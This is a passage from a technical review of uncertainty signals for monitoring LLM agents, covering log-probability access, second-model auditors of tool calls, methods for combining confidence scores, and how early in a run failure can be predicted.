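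Even when a provider returns log-probabilities, they may not be enough to compute entropy. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested several GPT-5 models with reasoning off. All of them returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 produced a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. A later post reports that GPT-5.4 could return 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4-mini still failed. Without the alternatives, an operator can still compute sequence probability and perplexity, but not entropy.

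Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude. The interface ignores requests for log-probabilities without producing an error, so a monitor might run for some time before anyone noticed the data were missing. It also returns only one answer per call, so ten samples take ten calls. Anthropic intends this interface mainly for testing, and its native interface may not have the same limits.

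Google added log-probabilities to Gemini on its cloud platform in July 2025, as Dong announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (2025). Later, a user wrote in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that they had worked for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro and then suddenly stopped. When J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, the reply was that the change was intentional and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities.

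Without log-probabilities, an operator can still use stated confidence, agreement between samples, the plain-count version of semantic entropy and signals from the agent's behaviour. The operator can also approximate P(True) by asking the model for a verdict many times and counting how often it writes "True", though this takes many calls instead of one, or get the probabilities from a different model.

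### Scoring a tool call with a second model

In Zhao and colleagues' method, a small open model acts as an auditor. It receives the same context and tool descriptions as the agent, plus the agent's proposed tool call. Because the text of the call already exists, the auditor can compute the probability of every token in one pass without generating any text. These probabilities measure how plausible the call is under the auditor model, not how confident the agent was.

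The method has four *readouts*, or ways to turn the auditor's probabilities into a score:

- **Verdict:** the probability of "YES" when the auditor is asked whether the call is correct. It is P(True) with a different model as the judge.
- **Teacher forcing:** the log-probabilities of the agent's exact call, counting only the tokens in argument values.
- **Request-PMI** (pointwise mutual information): the log-probability of those values, minus their log-probability when the user's request is hidden.
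- **Tool-choice competition:** whether the auditor prefers the agent's function to similar ones.

The subtraction in request-PMI corrects for values that are likely whatever the user asks. Suppose the auditor gives the currency "USD" a probability of 0.90 with the request and 0.85 without it. The difference in log-probability is only 0.06. If the request raises an account number's probability from 0.0001 to 0.6, the difference is 8.7, which suggests the number came from the request. A correct default value would get a low score, so this readout could raise false alarms on routine arguments.

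The best readout depends on the kind of error. The table gives AUROC with Qwen3-32B as the auditor. A dash means the readout doesn't apply or has no reported result.

| Task set | Verdict | Teacher forcing | Request-PMI | Agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, code that operates apps | 0.89 | – | – | 0.79 |
| BFCL, ordinary multi-turn tasks | 0.73 | 0.63 | – | 0.70 |
| BFCL, a required argument is missing | 0.52 | 0.57 | – | 0.53 |
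| NESTFUL, calls that use earlier results | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| xLAM, single tool calls | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The verdict worked best for judging whether the action as a whole was right, and teacher forcing worked best when the risk lay in the argument values. On BFCL tasks where a needed function was missing, tool-choice competition reached 0.68, compared with 0.59 for the verdict. On xLAM, the verdict fell close to chance when the researchers compared the probabilities of "YES" and "NO" directly instead of reading them from the token that the auditor generated.

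If the correct call needs an unusual value, the auditor may assign a higher probability under teacher forcing to a wrong call with a common value. Zhao and colleagues therefore use labelled examples to decide whether a high score should count for or against a call.

The auditor's verdict had its largest advantage over stated confidence on hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench. On 139 programs, the verdict had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. However, the auditor in this test was a large open model. The result shows that another capable model can spot errors that the agent doesn't report, but it provides little evidence about how well the small auditors would do.

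The small auditor had a much narrower lead. Over 2,439 actions from five other task sets, its verdict scored 0.022 higher than the agent's stated confidence, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.043. On database queries, the large auditor scored 0.733, the small one 0.685 and the agent itself 0.715. The small auditor did better with request-PMI on xLAM, where it scored 0.07 to 0.28 higher than the stated confidence of three other agents.

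### Why resampling a single call often fails

Zhao and colleagues also compared the auditor with agreement across five samples of the same tool call. For two sizes of one unnamed commercial model, 94% to 96% of the repeated calls were identical. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for the readouts based on argument values.

The AUROC is low mostly because so many calls tie. Suppose 60 of 100 calls are correct and 40 are wrong, and 95 of the 100 come out the same in every sample, so they all get the top score. Even if the other five are all wrong, so every disagreement marks an error, AUROC is only 0.56, because the remaining 35 wrong calls tie with the 60 correct ones. Taking more samples would help only if it separated some of the tied calls.

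Agreement did much better for two open models whose calls varied more, reaching 0.76 to 0.81, and the auditor didn't clearly beat it. Mehta's results are also compatible with this, since whole runs have more chances to differ than single calls do. If five independent calls each have a 95% chance of being repeated exactly, the whole sequence has only a 77% chance.

The auditor is also cheaper than resampling a leading model. With a 14-billion-parameter auditor and about 1,500 tokens of context, teacher forcing took 159 milliseconds on one graphics processor and the verdict took 123. Running the auditor while the tool executes hides this delay, but then the score arrives too late to stop the call. The 14-billion-parameter model matched the 32-billion one to within 0.015 AUROC on teacher forcing, but its verdict was worse by as much as 0.12, so an operator who relies on the verdict may need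 the larger one. (Zhao and colleagues also combine the readouts into one score and feed it back to agents during live tasks.)

No auditor of this kind can detect some errors. If a tool returns stale data, the auditor has the same stale data as the agent, so a call based on it can look entirely correct. If the agent omits a necessary action, there is no call to score. Zhao and colleagues found that such omissions were the main cause of failure on τ²-bench, and they don't recommend using the method to judge individual calls there.

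## Combining the signals into one confidence score

An operator with several signals needs one number to compare with a threshold. The signals have different units: mean entropy is in nats, stated confidence runs from 0 to 1, and repeated commands are a count. They also point in different directions, since high entropy is a bad sign and high agreement is a good one. Before combining them, the operator has to put them on one scale and check that a higher score on each signal always means the system is more likely to be correct.

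### One scale and one direction

In a plain average, the signal that varies most has the most influence. If an agent's entropy-based confidence stays between 0.95 and 0.99 while its stated confidence ranges from 0.5 to 1, entropy can move the average by at most 0.02 and stated confidence by up to 0.25, even if entropy is the better signal. One remedy is to replace each score with its rank among past outputs, so that a score above 80% of the past ones becomes 0.8. This gives every signal the same spread but discards the size of the gaps between scores. With enough labelled outputs, an operator can instead convert each score into the success rate of past outputs with similar scores.

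A signal that tends to be higher when the system is wrong harms a combined confidence score more than a signal on the wrong scale does. Suppose stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.65 and an entropy-based score has an AUROC of 0.25. If the two are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, their average has an AUROC of about 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Reversing the entropy score before averaging raises the average's AUROC to 0.77, slightly better than the reversed score alone (0.75).

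Teacher forcing, one of the scores that Zhao and colleagues take from a second model, can be higher when the answer is less reliable. They use labelled examples, separate from the test data, to decide whether a high score should raise or lower confidence, and they warn against reusing that decision on a different kind of task.

Finding the direction of a weak signal takes many labels. With 20 correct and 20 wrong outputs, a signal whose true AUROC is 0.55 will look reversed about 29% of the time. With 200 of each, the chance falls to about 4%. For a signal with a true AUROC of 0.65, the smaller sample is usually enough.

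### One output under four rules

Suppose a refund call has an entropy-based confidence of 0.9, a cross-sample agreement of 0.4 and a stated confidence of 0.8, and the agent may proceed if the combined score is at least 0.5.

| Rule | Combined score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | proceeds |
| Geometric mean | 0.66 | proceeds |
| Minimum | 0.40 | stopped |
| Product | 0.29 | stopped |

Part of this disagreement is due to scale. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product, so the two rules always rank outputs in the same order, yet they give opposite results here. Three scores of 0.75 have a geometric mean of 0.75 but a product of only 0.42, so a threshold chosen for one rule can't be reused for another.

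The mean works well when the signals are noisy measurements of the same thing, because their errors partly cancel. If each signal detects a different kind of failure, the minimum is more suitable, because one low score is enough to stop the call. However, taking the minimum also produces more false alarms than using any one of the signals alone. If three independent signals each fall below the threshold on 5% of correct outputs, the minimum will fall below it on 14% of them.

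A weighted average lets the better signals count for more. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) describes two versions. BSDetector, by Chen and Mueller, averages agreement across samples with the model's judgement of its own answer. In an earlier paper, Bouchard and Chauhan tuned the weights on labelled answers, and the tuned average beat the individual signals on short questions.

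### Keeping the largest risk

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, apply the logic of the minimum to agent runs. Because they measure risk instead of confidence, their rule takes a maximum. TRACER computes up to four risks for each turn:

- **Surprisal:** the average negative log-probability of the turn's content words.
- **Repetition:** how closely the turn resembles a recent one, as similarity of meaning multiplied by the share of words in common.
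- **Tool mismatch:** how far a tool's result is in meaning from the call.
- **User mismatch:** how far the user's reply is in meaning from the agent's message.

The last three risks have adjustable weights, and the largest risk becomes the turn's risk. If an agent confidently repeats a failed request, its surprisal might be 0.2, its repetition 0.85 and its tool mismatch 0.3. With all weights at 1, the turn's risk is 0.85.

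The score for the run then combines the risk of the worst turn with the average risk of the worst few. Suppose one of ten turns has a risk of 0.9, another has 0.5 and the other eight have 0.2. The mean of all ten is 0.30, while the mean of the worst two is 0.70. Weighting that 0.70 and the worst turn's 0.9 equally gives a score of 0.80.

The researchers tested three models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service test. The table shows AUROC averaged over the nine combinations of model and task domain.

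| Score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.567 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.609 |
| TRACER's risks, multiplied | 0.644 |
| TRACER's risks, added | 0.702 |
| TRACER's risks, maximum | 0.726 |

The maximum came first in all nine combinations, but its lead over the next-best rule was between 0.004 and 0.050, and the airline set has only 50 tasks. Adding the risks instead of taking the maximum would have kept about 85% of the improvement over token entropy, so most of it must come from something both versions share, such as the extra signals, the emphasis on the worst turns or the tuning of the weights on labelled runs.

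Two details would matter outside the benchmark. The surprisal measure leaves out numbers, so doubt about an amount or an account number doesn't count. And the user in τ²-bench is itself a language model, which means that TRACER can use the probabilities behind the user's words as well. A real customer has none. Using only the agent's side of the conversation, Tayebati and colleagues measured a mean AUROC of 0.648. (TRACER could still compare the text of a real customer's messages with the agent's, so the loss might be smaller.)

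### Multiplying uncertainties

Multiplying confidence scores gives a low result if any one score is low. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, multiply to 0.36. Multiplying the matching uncertainties, 0.1 and 0.6, gives a combined uncertainty of only 0.06, so one reassuring signal is enough for the output to pass as reliable.

CoCoA, which Vashurin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a product of this second kind. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, give the formula as

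uncertainty = (−log P(answer)) × (average difference in meaning between the answer and the other samples)

An answer with a probability of 0.135 has a negative log-probability of 2.0. If the other samples differ from it by 0.3 on average, its CoCoA score is 0.6. If they repeat its claim in almost the same words, so that the average difference is only 0.02, the score is 0.04. A model that gives an outdated baggage allowance in every sample would thus get a low uncertainty score even if it assigned its wording a low probability.

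The evidence on CoCoA is mixed. Pawar and colleagues compared 13 methods on 26 combinations of model and dataset, and one of CoCoA's two versions was best or tied for best in seven. Four of those were on AmbigQA, a set of questions with more than one valid answer. CoCoA never came first among the scores that Chauhan and colleagues compared.

Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, multiply token entropy by a measure taken from inside the model. At every token, each layer of a language model produces a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that one can treat as a vector. The researchers measure how many different directions these vectors take over the course of an answer:

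S = −log(sum of squared inner products over all pairs of vectors / (sum of squared lengths)²) / log(number of tokens)

The first sum includes each vector paired with itself. S is 0 if the vectors are identical and 1 if they have equal lengths and are all at right angles. The idea is that the vectors stay close together when the model recalls a fact it has learned well, and wander when it makes something up. The final score, called GLU, averages S over the layers and computes

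GLU = (1 + S) × token uncertainty

The token uncertainty uses only the most uncertain tokens in the answer. For each one, it multiplies the entropy by a measure of how little the model's raw scores support the leading candidates.

Medina and colleagues say that GLU detects answers that are confident but wrong, though the formula limits how far it can do so. Because 1 + S is never more than 2, the hidden states can at most double the token score. An answer with no token uncertainty gets a GLU of zero regardless of its hidden states. An answer with a token uncertainty of 0.10 can get a higher GLU than one with 0.15, but not higher than one with 0.25.

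GLU had a mean AUROC of 0.676 over 18 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 0.655 for the plain average log-probability. No reported variant uses GLU's token score without the hidden-state measure, so it isn't clear how much of this small gain comes from the hidden states.

Adding the two measures instead of multiplying them gave only 0.621, which the researchers take as evidence for multiplication. But the poor result may come from a sign error. The printed formula gives the token score a minus sign, so that it falls as uncertainty rises, and then adds S, which rises with uncertainty. If the code follows the formula, the two measures partly cancel.

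GLU's score was also reversed when its inputs were. For the model Gemma on LongForm, a set of long written answers, the AUROC was 0.343 for a token-based score, 0.354 for an attention-based score and 0.358 for GLU. GLU uses no labelled answers, so it cannot detect that its inputs are reversed.

### Averaging ranks

Zhao and colleagues average the ranks of their second model's readouts, after flipping any readout that tends to be higher for incorrect calls. Suppose a call ranks above 90% of other calls on the verdict (the probability of "YES" when asked whether the call is correct) and above 20% on teacher forcing. If teacher forcing needs flipping on this kind of task, the 20% becomes 80% and the combined score is 0.85. Without the flip, it would be 0.55.

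The table shows AUROC for the two readouts and for their combination.

| Task set | Verdict | Teacher forcing | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, ordinary multi-turn tasks | 0.733 | 0.633 | 0.720 |
| BFCL, long multi-turn tasks | 0.719 | 0.640 | 0.700 |
| BFCL, short structured calls | 0.711 | 0.549 | 0.700 |
| BFCL, parallel calls | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.695 |
| NESTFUL, calls that use earlier results | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.655 |
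| BFCL, a required argument is missing | 0.517 | 0.573 | about 0.62 |

Averaging the verdict with teacher forcing lowered the AUROC slightly where the verdict was clearly the better signal. Where the two were about equally good, or both weak, the average beat either one alone. An operator who can't tell in advance what kind of error to expect might accept the slightly lower AUROC in the top three rows to get the higher AUROC in the bottom three.

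The researchers measure this protection as *regret*, the difference in AUROC between a fixed choice and the best option for each task set. The largest regret was 0.180 for always using the verdict, 0.165 for always using teacher forcing and 0.019 for the combination. But the 0.019 figure uses a trained classifier's result for the missing-argument tasks (0.697, on the subset of calls that had arguments). Against that result, the plain rank average has a regret of nearly 0.08. It is still safer than either readout alone, but by a smaller margin than with the 0.019 figure.

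More signals don't always help. Adding request-PMI, the readout that discounts values likely under any request, lowered the combined AUROC on NESTFUL from 0.655 to 0.625. On 216 short structured calls, a rank average of 16 readouts reached 0.764, versus 0.706 for the usual pair, but the 95% interval for the difference just included zero. A trained classifier with the same 16 inputs scored 0.733, so training on labels gave it no advantage over simple averaging.

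### Training a classifier on the signals

Training can set the scale, direction and weight of every signal at once. The simplest common choice is logistic regression, which adds up the weighted signals and converts the sum z to a probability:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Suppose training on past refunds gives z = −1.5 + 3 × agreement + 1 × stated confidence − 2 × entropy. For an agreement of 0.4, a stated confidence of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.2 nats, z is 0.1 and the combined confidence is 0.52. Because the weight on entropy is negative, higher entropy lowers the confidence. The constant, −1.5, shifts the scores to match the overall success rate in the training data.

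Chauhan and colleagues compared logistic regression, a tuned weighted average and two methods that combine many decision trees (random forests and gradient boosting). They tested four commercial models on nine datasets of short questions, programming problems and long answers split into separate claims. The inputs included token probabilities, agreement among ten samples and the models' own judgements. The best trained combination had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 settings. It also had the lowest ECE of any method in 29 settings, and its ECE never exceeded 0.06.

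The AUROC comparison is between the single score and the combination, out of four, that did best on the test data. An operator couldn't know beforehand which ones these would be. Combining scores also raised AUROC only modestly, by 0.01 to 0.02 on code and by an average of 0.03 on short questions, where the largest gain was about 0.07.

The next table averages the short-question results over 20 combinations of model and dataset, according to which scores the classifier could use.

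| Available scores | Best single score | Best combination | Combination ahead in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.722 | 0.729 | 11 of 20 |
| Scores that need no token probabilities | 0.758 | 0.787 | 19 of 20 |
| All scores | 0.788 | 0.819 | 18 of 20 |

Combining six token-probability scores, two of them based on entropy, brought little benefit. Combinations without token probabilities did 0.032 worse than the full set, a difference as large as the whole gain from combining all the scores, though the researchers call these combinations nearly as effective. The rows aren't perfectly comparable. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA, the best of all the scores is listed at 0.818 and the best of a smaller group at 0.828, which couldn't happen if both used the same test data.

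The weighted average usually levelled off after 100 to 200 labelled answers and logistic regression after 200 to 300, while the more complex tree-based methods kept improving for longer. The number of wrong answers in the sample matters more than its total size. If a model is right 90% of the time, 100 labelled answers would give an operator only about ten failures to learn from.

A combination trained on one dataset also worked on closely related ones, such as another collection of mathematics problems. It beat the best single score in 23 of 28 transfers, and its AUROC was never more than 0.03 below that of a combination trained on the target dataset. Chauhan and colleagues did not test transfer from mathematics to factual questions, or from one model to another.

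### Choosing between token and semantic signals

Pawar and colleagues tried two trained methods for combining token probabilities with semantic entropy. Both sample several answers to each question, usually ten. The *stacked* method feeds features of both kinds into one logistic regression. The *gated* method uses semantic entropy unless all the samples mean the same thing. In that case semantic entropy is zero and uninformative, so a classifier based on token features produces the score.

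The gated method returns an entropy from one branch and a probability from the other, and the two are not on a comparable scale. If nine of ten answers to a question agree, the entropy is 0.33 nats. If all ten agree but the token classifier gives an error probability of 0.4, the question counts as more suspicious than the first one. This may be one reason the gated method was best in only three of the 26 combinations of model and dataset.

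The stacked method was best or tied for best in 11 cases, and within 0.05 AUROC of the best in 20. But the advantage of training disappeared with GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, where methods that need no labels were best or tied for best on six of seven datasets. One of them, TopK, adds the mean entropy over the samples to the variance of their log-probabilities. GPT-5.4's interface returned only one candidate per token, which made the entropy term zero, so TopK's score was the variance alone.

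These rankings are tentative. The datasets have between 30 and 200 questions, and on each one the leader's confidence interval overlapped at least one competitor's.

### Forty-eight features of a run

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, extend this approach to whole agent runs. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), computes 48 features, nearly all from the token probabilities of a finished run, and feeds them to a logistic regression. The features fall into four groups:

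| Group | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | change in average confidence from one turn to the next |
| Position | 14 | confidence in the first and last turns |
| Stability | 10 | variation in confidence within turns |
| Structure | 5 | number of turns, tokens per turn |

A reduced version penalises large weights in a way that sets many of them to zero. It kept an average of about 8 features on one benchmark and 23 on another.

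The most useful features depended on the task. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the first and last turns mattered most. On SimpleQA, which asks for single facts, the weight was spread over dynamics, stability and position. Across eight benchmarks with five training runs each, no feature had the largest weight in more than 5 of the 40 runs. The variation in tokens per turn and the gap between the last turn's highest token confidence and its average each had the largest weight in 5 runs.

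Turn length probably influences the score more than the feature names suggest. The feature most often among the top five, mean "attention entropy", divides each token's confidence by the turn's total and takes the entropy of the resulting shares. It measures neither attention nor token entropy. For 20 tokens with a probability of 0.97 each, the result is 3.00, and it falls only to 2.99 if one token drops to 0.5. For 200 tokens at 0.97, it is 5.30. The feature therefore barely changes when one token has low confidence, and mostly reflects the logarithm of the turn's length.

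An ablation supports the same conclusion. On 3,446 runs pooled from seven benchmarks, all 48 features together reached an AUROC of 0.843, and the five structural features, which need no token probabilities, reached 0.783. Pooling inflates both figures, because a score that only reflects which benchmark a run came from can still separate easy tasks from hard ones. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the reduced version on each of these benchmarks separately, AUROC averaged 0.72.

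### How much of the calibration gain could a constant match?

HTC's most impressive result is on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of extremely difficult expert questions. ECE was 0.656 for the agent's stated confidence and 0.031 for the reduced version of HTC. AUROC improved much less, from 0.614 to 0.644.

To find out how much of the improvement a constant forecast would match, we need the agent's success rate, which the results for another baseline imply. Using the average token confidence of the last turn gave an ECE of 0.686 and a Brier score of 0.561. For a score that is too high by roughly the same amount everywhere,

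Brier score ≈ p(1 − p) + gap²

where p is the success rate and the gap is about equal to the ECE. Subtracting 0.686² from 0.561 leaves 0.090, so p is about 10%.

A monitor that gave every run a score of 0.10 would therefore have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of about 0.09, about the same as HTC's 0.090. This constant score would match HTC's entire improvement in calibration. HTC does rank runs better than the constant, with an AUROC of 0.644 instead of 0.5, but its ranking is only slightly better than the one from stated confidence.

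The same estimate is more favourable to HTC on easier benchmarks. The success rates and constant forecasts in this table are approximate.

| Benchmark | Success rate | Brier: stated | Brier: constant | Brier: HTC | AUROC: stated | AUROC: HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 0.531 | 0.09 | 0.090 | 0.614 | 0.644 |
| GPQA | 37% | 0.523 | 0.23 | 0.213 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| SimpleQA | 77% | 0.196 | 0.18 | 0.140 | 0.655 | 0.752 |

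On SimpleQA, HTC's Brier score was about a fifth lower than the constant's, and its AUROC was 0.10 higher than that of stated confidence. This improvement could help an operator decide which answers to check.

Zhang and colleagues also compared HTC with *temperature scaling*, a standard correction that makes scores less extreme. Temperature scaling left an ECE of 0.436 on Humanity's Last Exam and had little chance of doing better, because it moves scores towards 0.5 but never past it. If nearly all the scores start above 0.5 and only 10% of runs succeed, ECE stays at 0.4 or more. A logistic regression on stated confidence alone would be a fairer baseline, because its constant term can lower all the scores together.

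The constant can also make a trained rule poorly calibrated on a new task. A version of HTC trained on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam as well as a version trained on that exam (an AUROC of 0.645 against 0.644), but its ECE was 0.504 because its scores still reflected the much higher success rate of MMLU-Pro. An operator could probably fix this by adjusting the constant on a small labelled sample from the new task.

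In other transfers, the ranking failed. The full version trained on SimpleQA had an AUROC of 0.473 on MATH-500, although its ECE was only 0.093. An operator who checked only calibration would have approved a monitor that ranked runs no better than chance.

The researchers propose a general calibrator, trained on seven benchmarks, for use on new tasks without retraining. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, it had the lowest ECE of the methods compared, at 0.118. But its Brier score of 0.245 was barely better than the 0.25 a monitor would get by giving every run a score of 0.5. Training on GAIA itself gave a better Brier score (0.233) and a better AUROC (0.686 against 0.647), even though the researchers used only the 165 tasks in GAIA's validation set.

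### When a second signal helps

Averaging helps more when the signals' errors overlap less. If two signals each have an AUROC of 0.70 and equally spread, bell-shaped scores, and they are independent among correct outputs and among wrong ones, their average has an AUROC of 0.77. If their correlation within each group is 0.5, the average has an AUROC of 0.73, and if it is 0.9, the AUROC is barely above 0.70.

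The quality of each signal also matters. Averaging a signal that scores 0.80 with an independent one that scores 0.55 gives about 0.75, so the weaker signal makes the result worse unless it has a small weight. Even with ideal weights, the pair would score only just above 0.80. This may be why Mehta got a slightly worse result after adding stated confidence, which performed close to chance, to a measure of consistency.

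The experiments fit this pattern. Mean entropy, maximum entropy and sequence probability all come from the same token probabilities, and combining such scores improved Chauhan and colleagues' results by less than 0.01 on average. Adding agreement and self-assessment, which can be low when token probabilities are high, improved them more. In *Proxy Confidence*, the verdict and teacher forcing come from one model but measure different things about a call, and their rank correlation was at most 0.36.

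Before adding a signal, an operator can test whether it detects errors that the existing one misses. Pawar and colleagues did this with semantic entropy as the existing signal and token uncertainty as the added one. Depending on the dataset, between 39% and 99% of wrong answers came from questions where all the samples had the same meaning, so semantic entropy was zero. For these questions, token uncertainty was typically higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven datasets.

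Both signals still missed many errors. Of the wrong answers that semantic entropy missed, between 21% and 56%, depending on the dataset, had lower token uncertainty than the median right answer. The expected share for an uninformative signal is 50%. Token uncertainty therefore catches a good part of what semantic entropy misses on the dataset with 21%, but it would not have helped on the one with 56%.

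## How early in a run the signals predict failure

A signal that detects failures well in finished runs may be poor at predicting them during a run, while there is still time to intervene.

### Confidence at the halfway point

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tracked five signals throughout each run. The agents answered research questions by searching the web and reading pages, with up to 80 tool calls per run. The questions came from BrowseComp (200 questions whose answers are hard to find online), its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh (289) and the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam (157). Five open models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, attempted each question eight times.

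The agents stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each tool call. The other four signals came from token probabilities: mean entropy, maximum entropy, perplexity and the negative log-probability of the least likely token. At the end of a run, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 over the 15 combinations of model and question set, while the mean entropy of the last turn had a mean AUROC of only 0.66. Averaging entropy over all the turns lowered the mean AUROC to 0.57, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 the signal was reversed, with AUROCs between 0.27 and 0.38.

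Halfway through the runs, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62. Li and colleagues also trained three kinds of classifier on all five signals together, and none beat stated confidence alone at any point. Combining the signals can't help much when none of them contains much information about the outcome.

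On average, 62 of every 100 runs failed. The reported precision and recall imply that a confidence threshold of 0.8 halfway through a run would flag about 56 of every 100 runs, of which 38 would fail. Flagging 56 runs at random would catch 35 failures. At the end of a run, a threshold of 0.9 would flag about 53 of every 100 runs, of which 47 would be failures.

The prompt's wording may partly explain the weak result. The model had to estimate how likely the tool call was to return useful information, not whether the run would succeed, and a useful search can occur in a run that later fails. This also makes it hard to interpret the reported overconfidence, with mean confidence at 77% halfway through and a success rate of 31%. With two other prompts that were about the final answer, AUROC also stayed low until late in the run, but these prompts were tested on only one model and two question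 sets.

An operator monitoring a live run also can't know when it is half over. The 50% mark is turn 6 in a 12-turn run and turn 30 in a 60-turn run. The operator would have to compare runs at the same turn number, which could give a different result.

### Agents that change direction

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to *path switching*. An agent often gives up one line of search and starts another, and its confidence in the abandoned line provides little information about the final answer.

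In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who had become ambassadors, with confidences of 70 and 65. It then added the Nobel Prize to its searches, and its confidence fell to 60 and 55. Next it opened a page about Francis L. Bartels, the correct answer, and its confidence rose to 95. A monitor that stopped runs when confidence fell below 60 would have ended this one just before the agent found him.

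The researchers detected switches by looking for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". In a check against 200 hand-labelled runs, nearly all the switches this method detected were real, but it missed about a quarter of the switches in those runs. It found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam.

In the five turns before the last switch, the rank correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15. Five turns after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. Hard questions might both cause more switching and make confidence less informative, so Li and colleagues repeated the comparison within groups of BrowseComp questions that GLM-4.7 solved about equally often.

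| Questions | Success rate | AUROC one turn before the last switch | AUROC five turns after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 4.8% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Medium | 50.3% | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Easy | 90.9% | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Difficulty therefore isn't the whole explanation, but closeness to the end might be. Turns after the last switch are late turns by definition, and confidence becomes more informative late in a run anyway. A better test would compare turns equally far from the end, some with a switch still to come and some without. Humanity's Last Exam raises a further doubt, because its runs contained far fewer switches and midway prediction was still weak. (The halfway analysis left out runs of fewer than 11 turns, so switching may have been more common in the runs it covered.)

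Halfway through GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs, a second model, GLM-5.1, predicted failure somewhat better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.56. GLM-5.1 read the unfinished runs and rated their risk from patterns such as repeated failed searches. Some of GLM-5.1's lead may come from run length, since a long run contains more failed searches by its halfway point than a short one. At the end of the runs, stated confidence was clearly better, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.81.

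### Retrying after the run or intervening midway

Li and colleagues then compared two existing ways to act on stated confidence, using two models and all three question sets. One, AUQ, intervenes during the run. When confidence falls below 0.8, the agent stops to reflect and replan until its confidence recovers or it runs out of turns. The other, BrowseConf-Neg, lets the agent finish. If the final confidence is below 0.9, the agent is told that its previous answer was probably wrong and starts over, for up to ten runs in total.

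With a similar number of turns, retrying after completion gave higher accuracy than retrying midway for both models on every question set. This fits the AUROC results, because a midway trigger with little predictive value interrupts many runs that would have succeeded. Accuracy also rose with each additional retry.

The two methods differ in context as well as timing, since a retry gives the agent an empty context and a hint about the earlier answer, while reflection continues from the same context. The experiment didn't include a restart at the halfway point or random retries, so it can't show how much of the advantage comes from waiting for a better signal. Retrying also suits research tasks because searching doesn't change the environment.

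### Calibration at checkpoints

Lin and colleagues propose *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error* (TC-ECE) to measure the calibration of estimates made before a run ends. At each *checkpoint*, such as the end of every turn, the monitor records its estimate of the probability that the run will succeed. After the run, the evaluator labels each of these estimates with the final outcome. The evaluator then computes the usual ECE over the checkpoints of all runs.

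Pooling estimates across checkpoints can hide large calibration errors. Suppose an agent always reports a confidence of 0.5, and 70% of the runs that reach one checkpoint succeed, but 30% of those that reach a later one do. If both checkpoints contribute the same number of estimates, the errors cancel and TC-ECE is zero, even though the agent is underconfident early and overconfident late.

Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six turns. At the first turn, the average estimated chance of success was about 0.49, and 66% of runs succeeded. Among the 15 runs that reached the sixth turn, the average estimate was still about 0.45, but only 13% succeeded. The pooled TC-ECE was 0.125, much smaller than the 0.32 gap between the average estimate and the success rate at the sixth turn. Recalibrating all the estimates together lowered the TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the gaps at late turns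 almost unchanged.

Lin and colleagues found the same late overconfidence in all four of their tests, including one with Gemini 3.1 Pro that had only 13 late checkpoints. They recommend reporting the average estimate minus the success rate separately for each turn number. Unlike the absolute gaps in ECE, these differences show whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident.

### How much the turn count reveals

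The number of turns so far can't predict failure at the start of a run, but it can still have a high AUROC when turns are pooled across runs. For example, one run might succeed after 3 turns and another fail after 10. If each turn is scored by its number, with lower numbers counting as more promising, comparing every turn of the successful run with every turn of the failed one gives an AUROC of 0.85. It is this high only because the failed run also has turns 4 to 10, since the two runs have identical scores at turns 1 to 3.

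Lin and colleagues therefore compared stated confidence with a *step-number baseline*, a logistic regression whose only input is the number of turns so far. The table shows results over all checkpoints.

| Test | AUROC: stated | AUROC: step number | TC-ECE: stated | TC-ECE: step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.209 | 0.021 |
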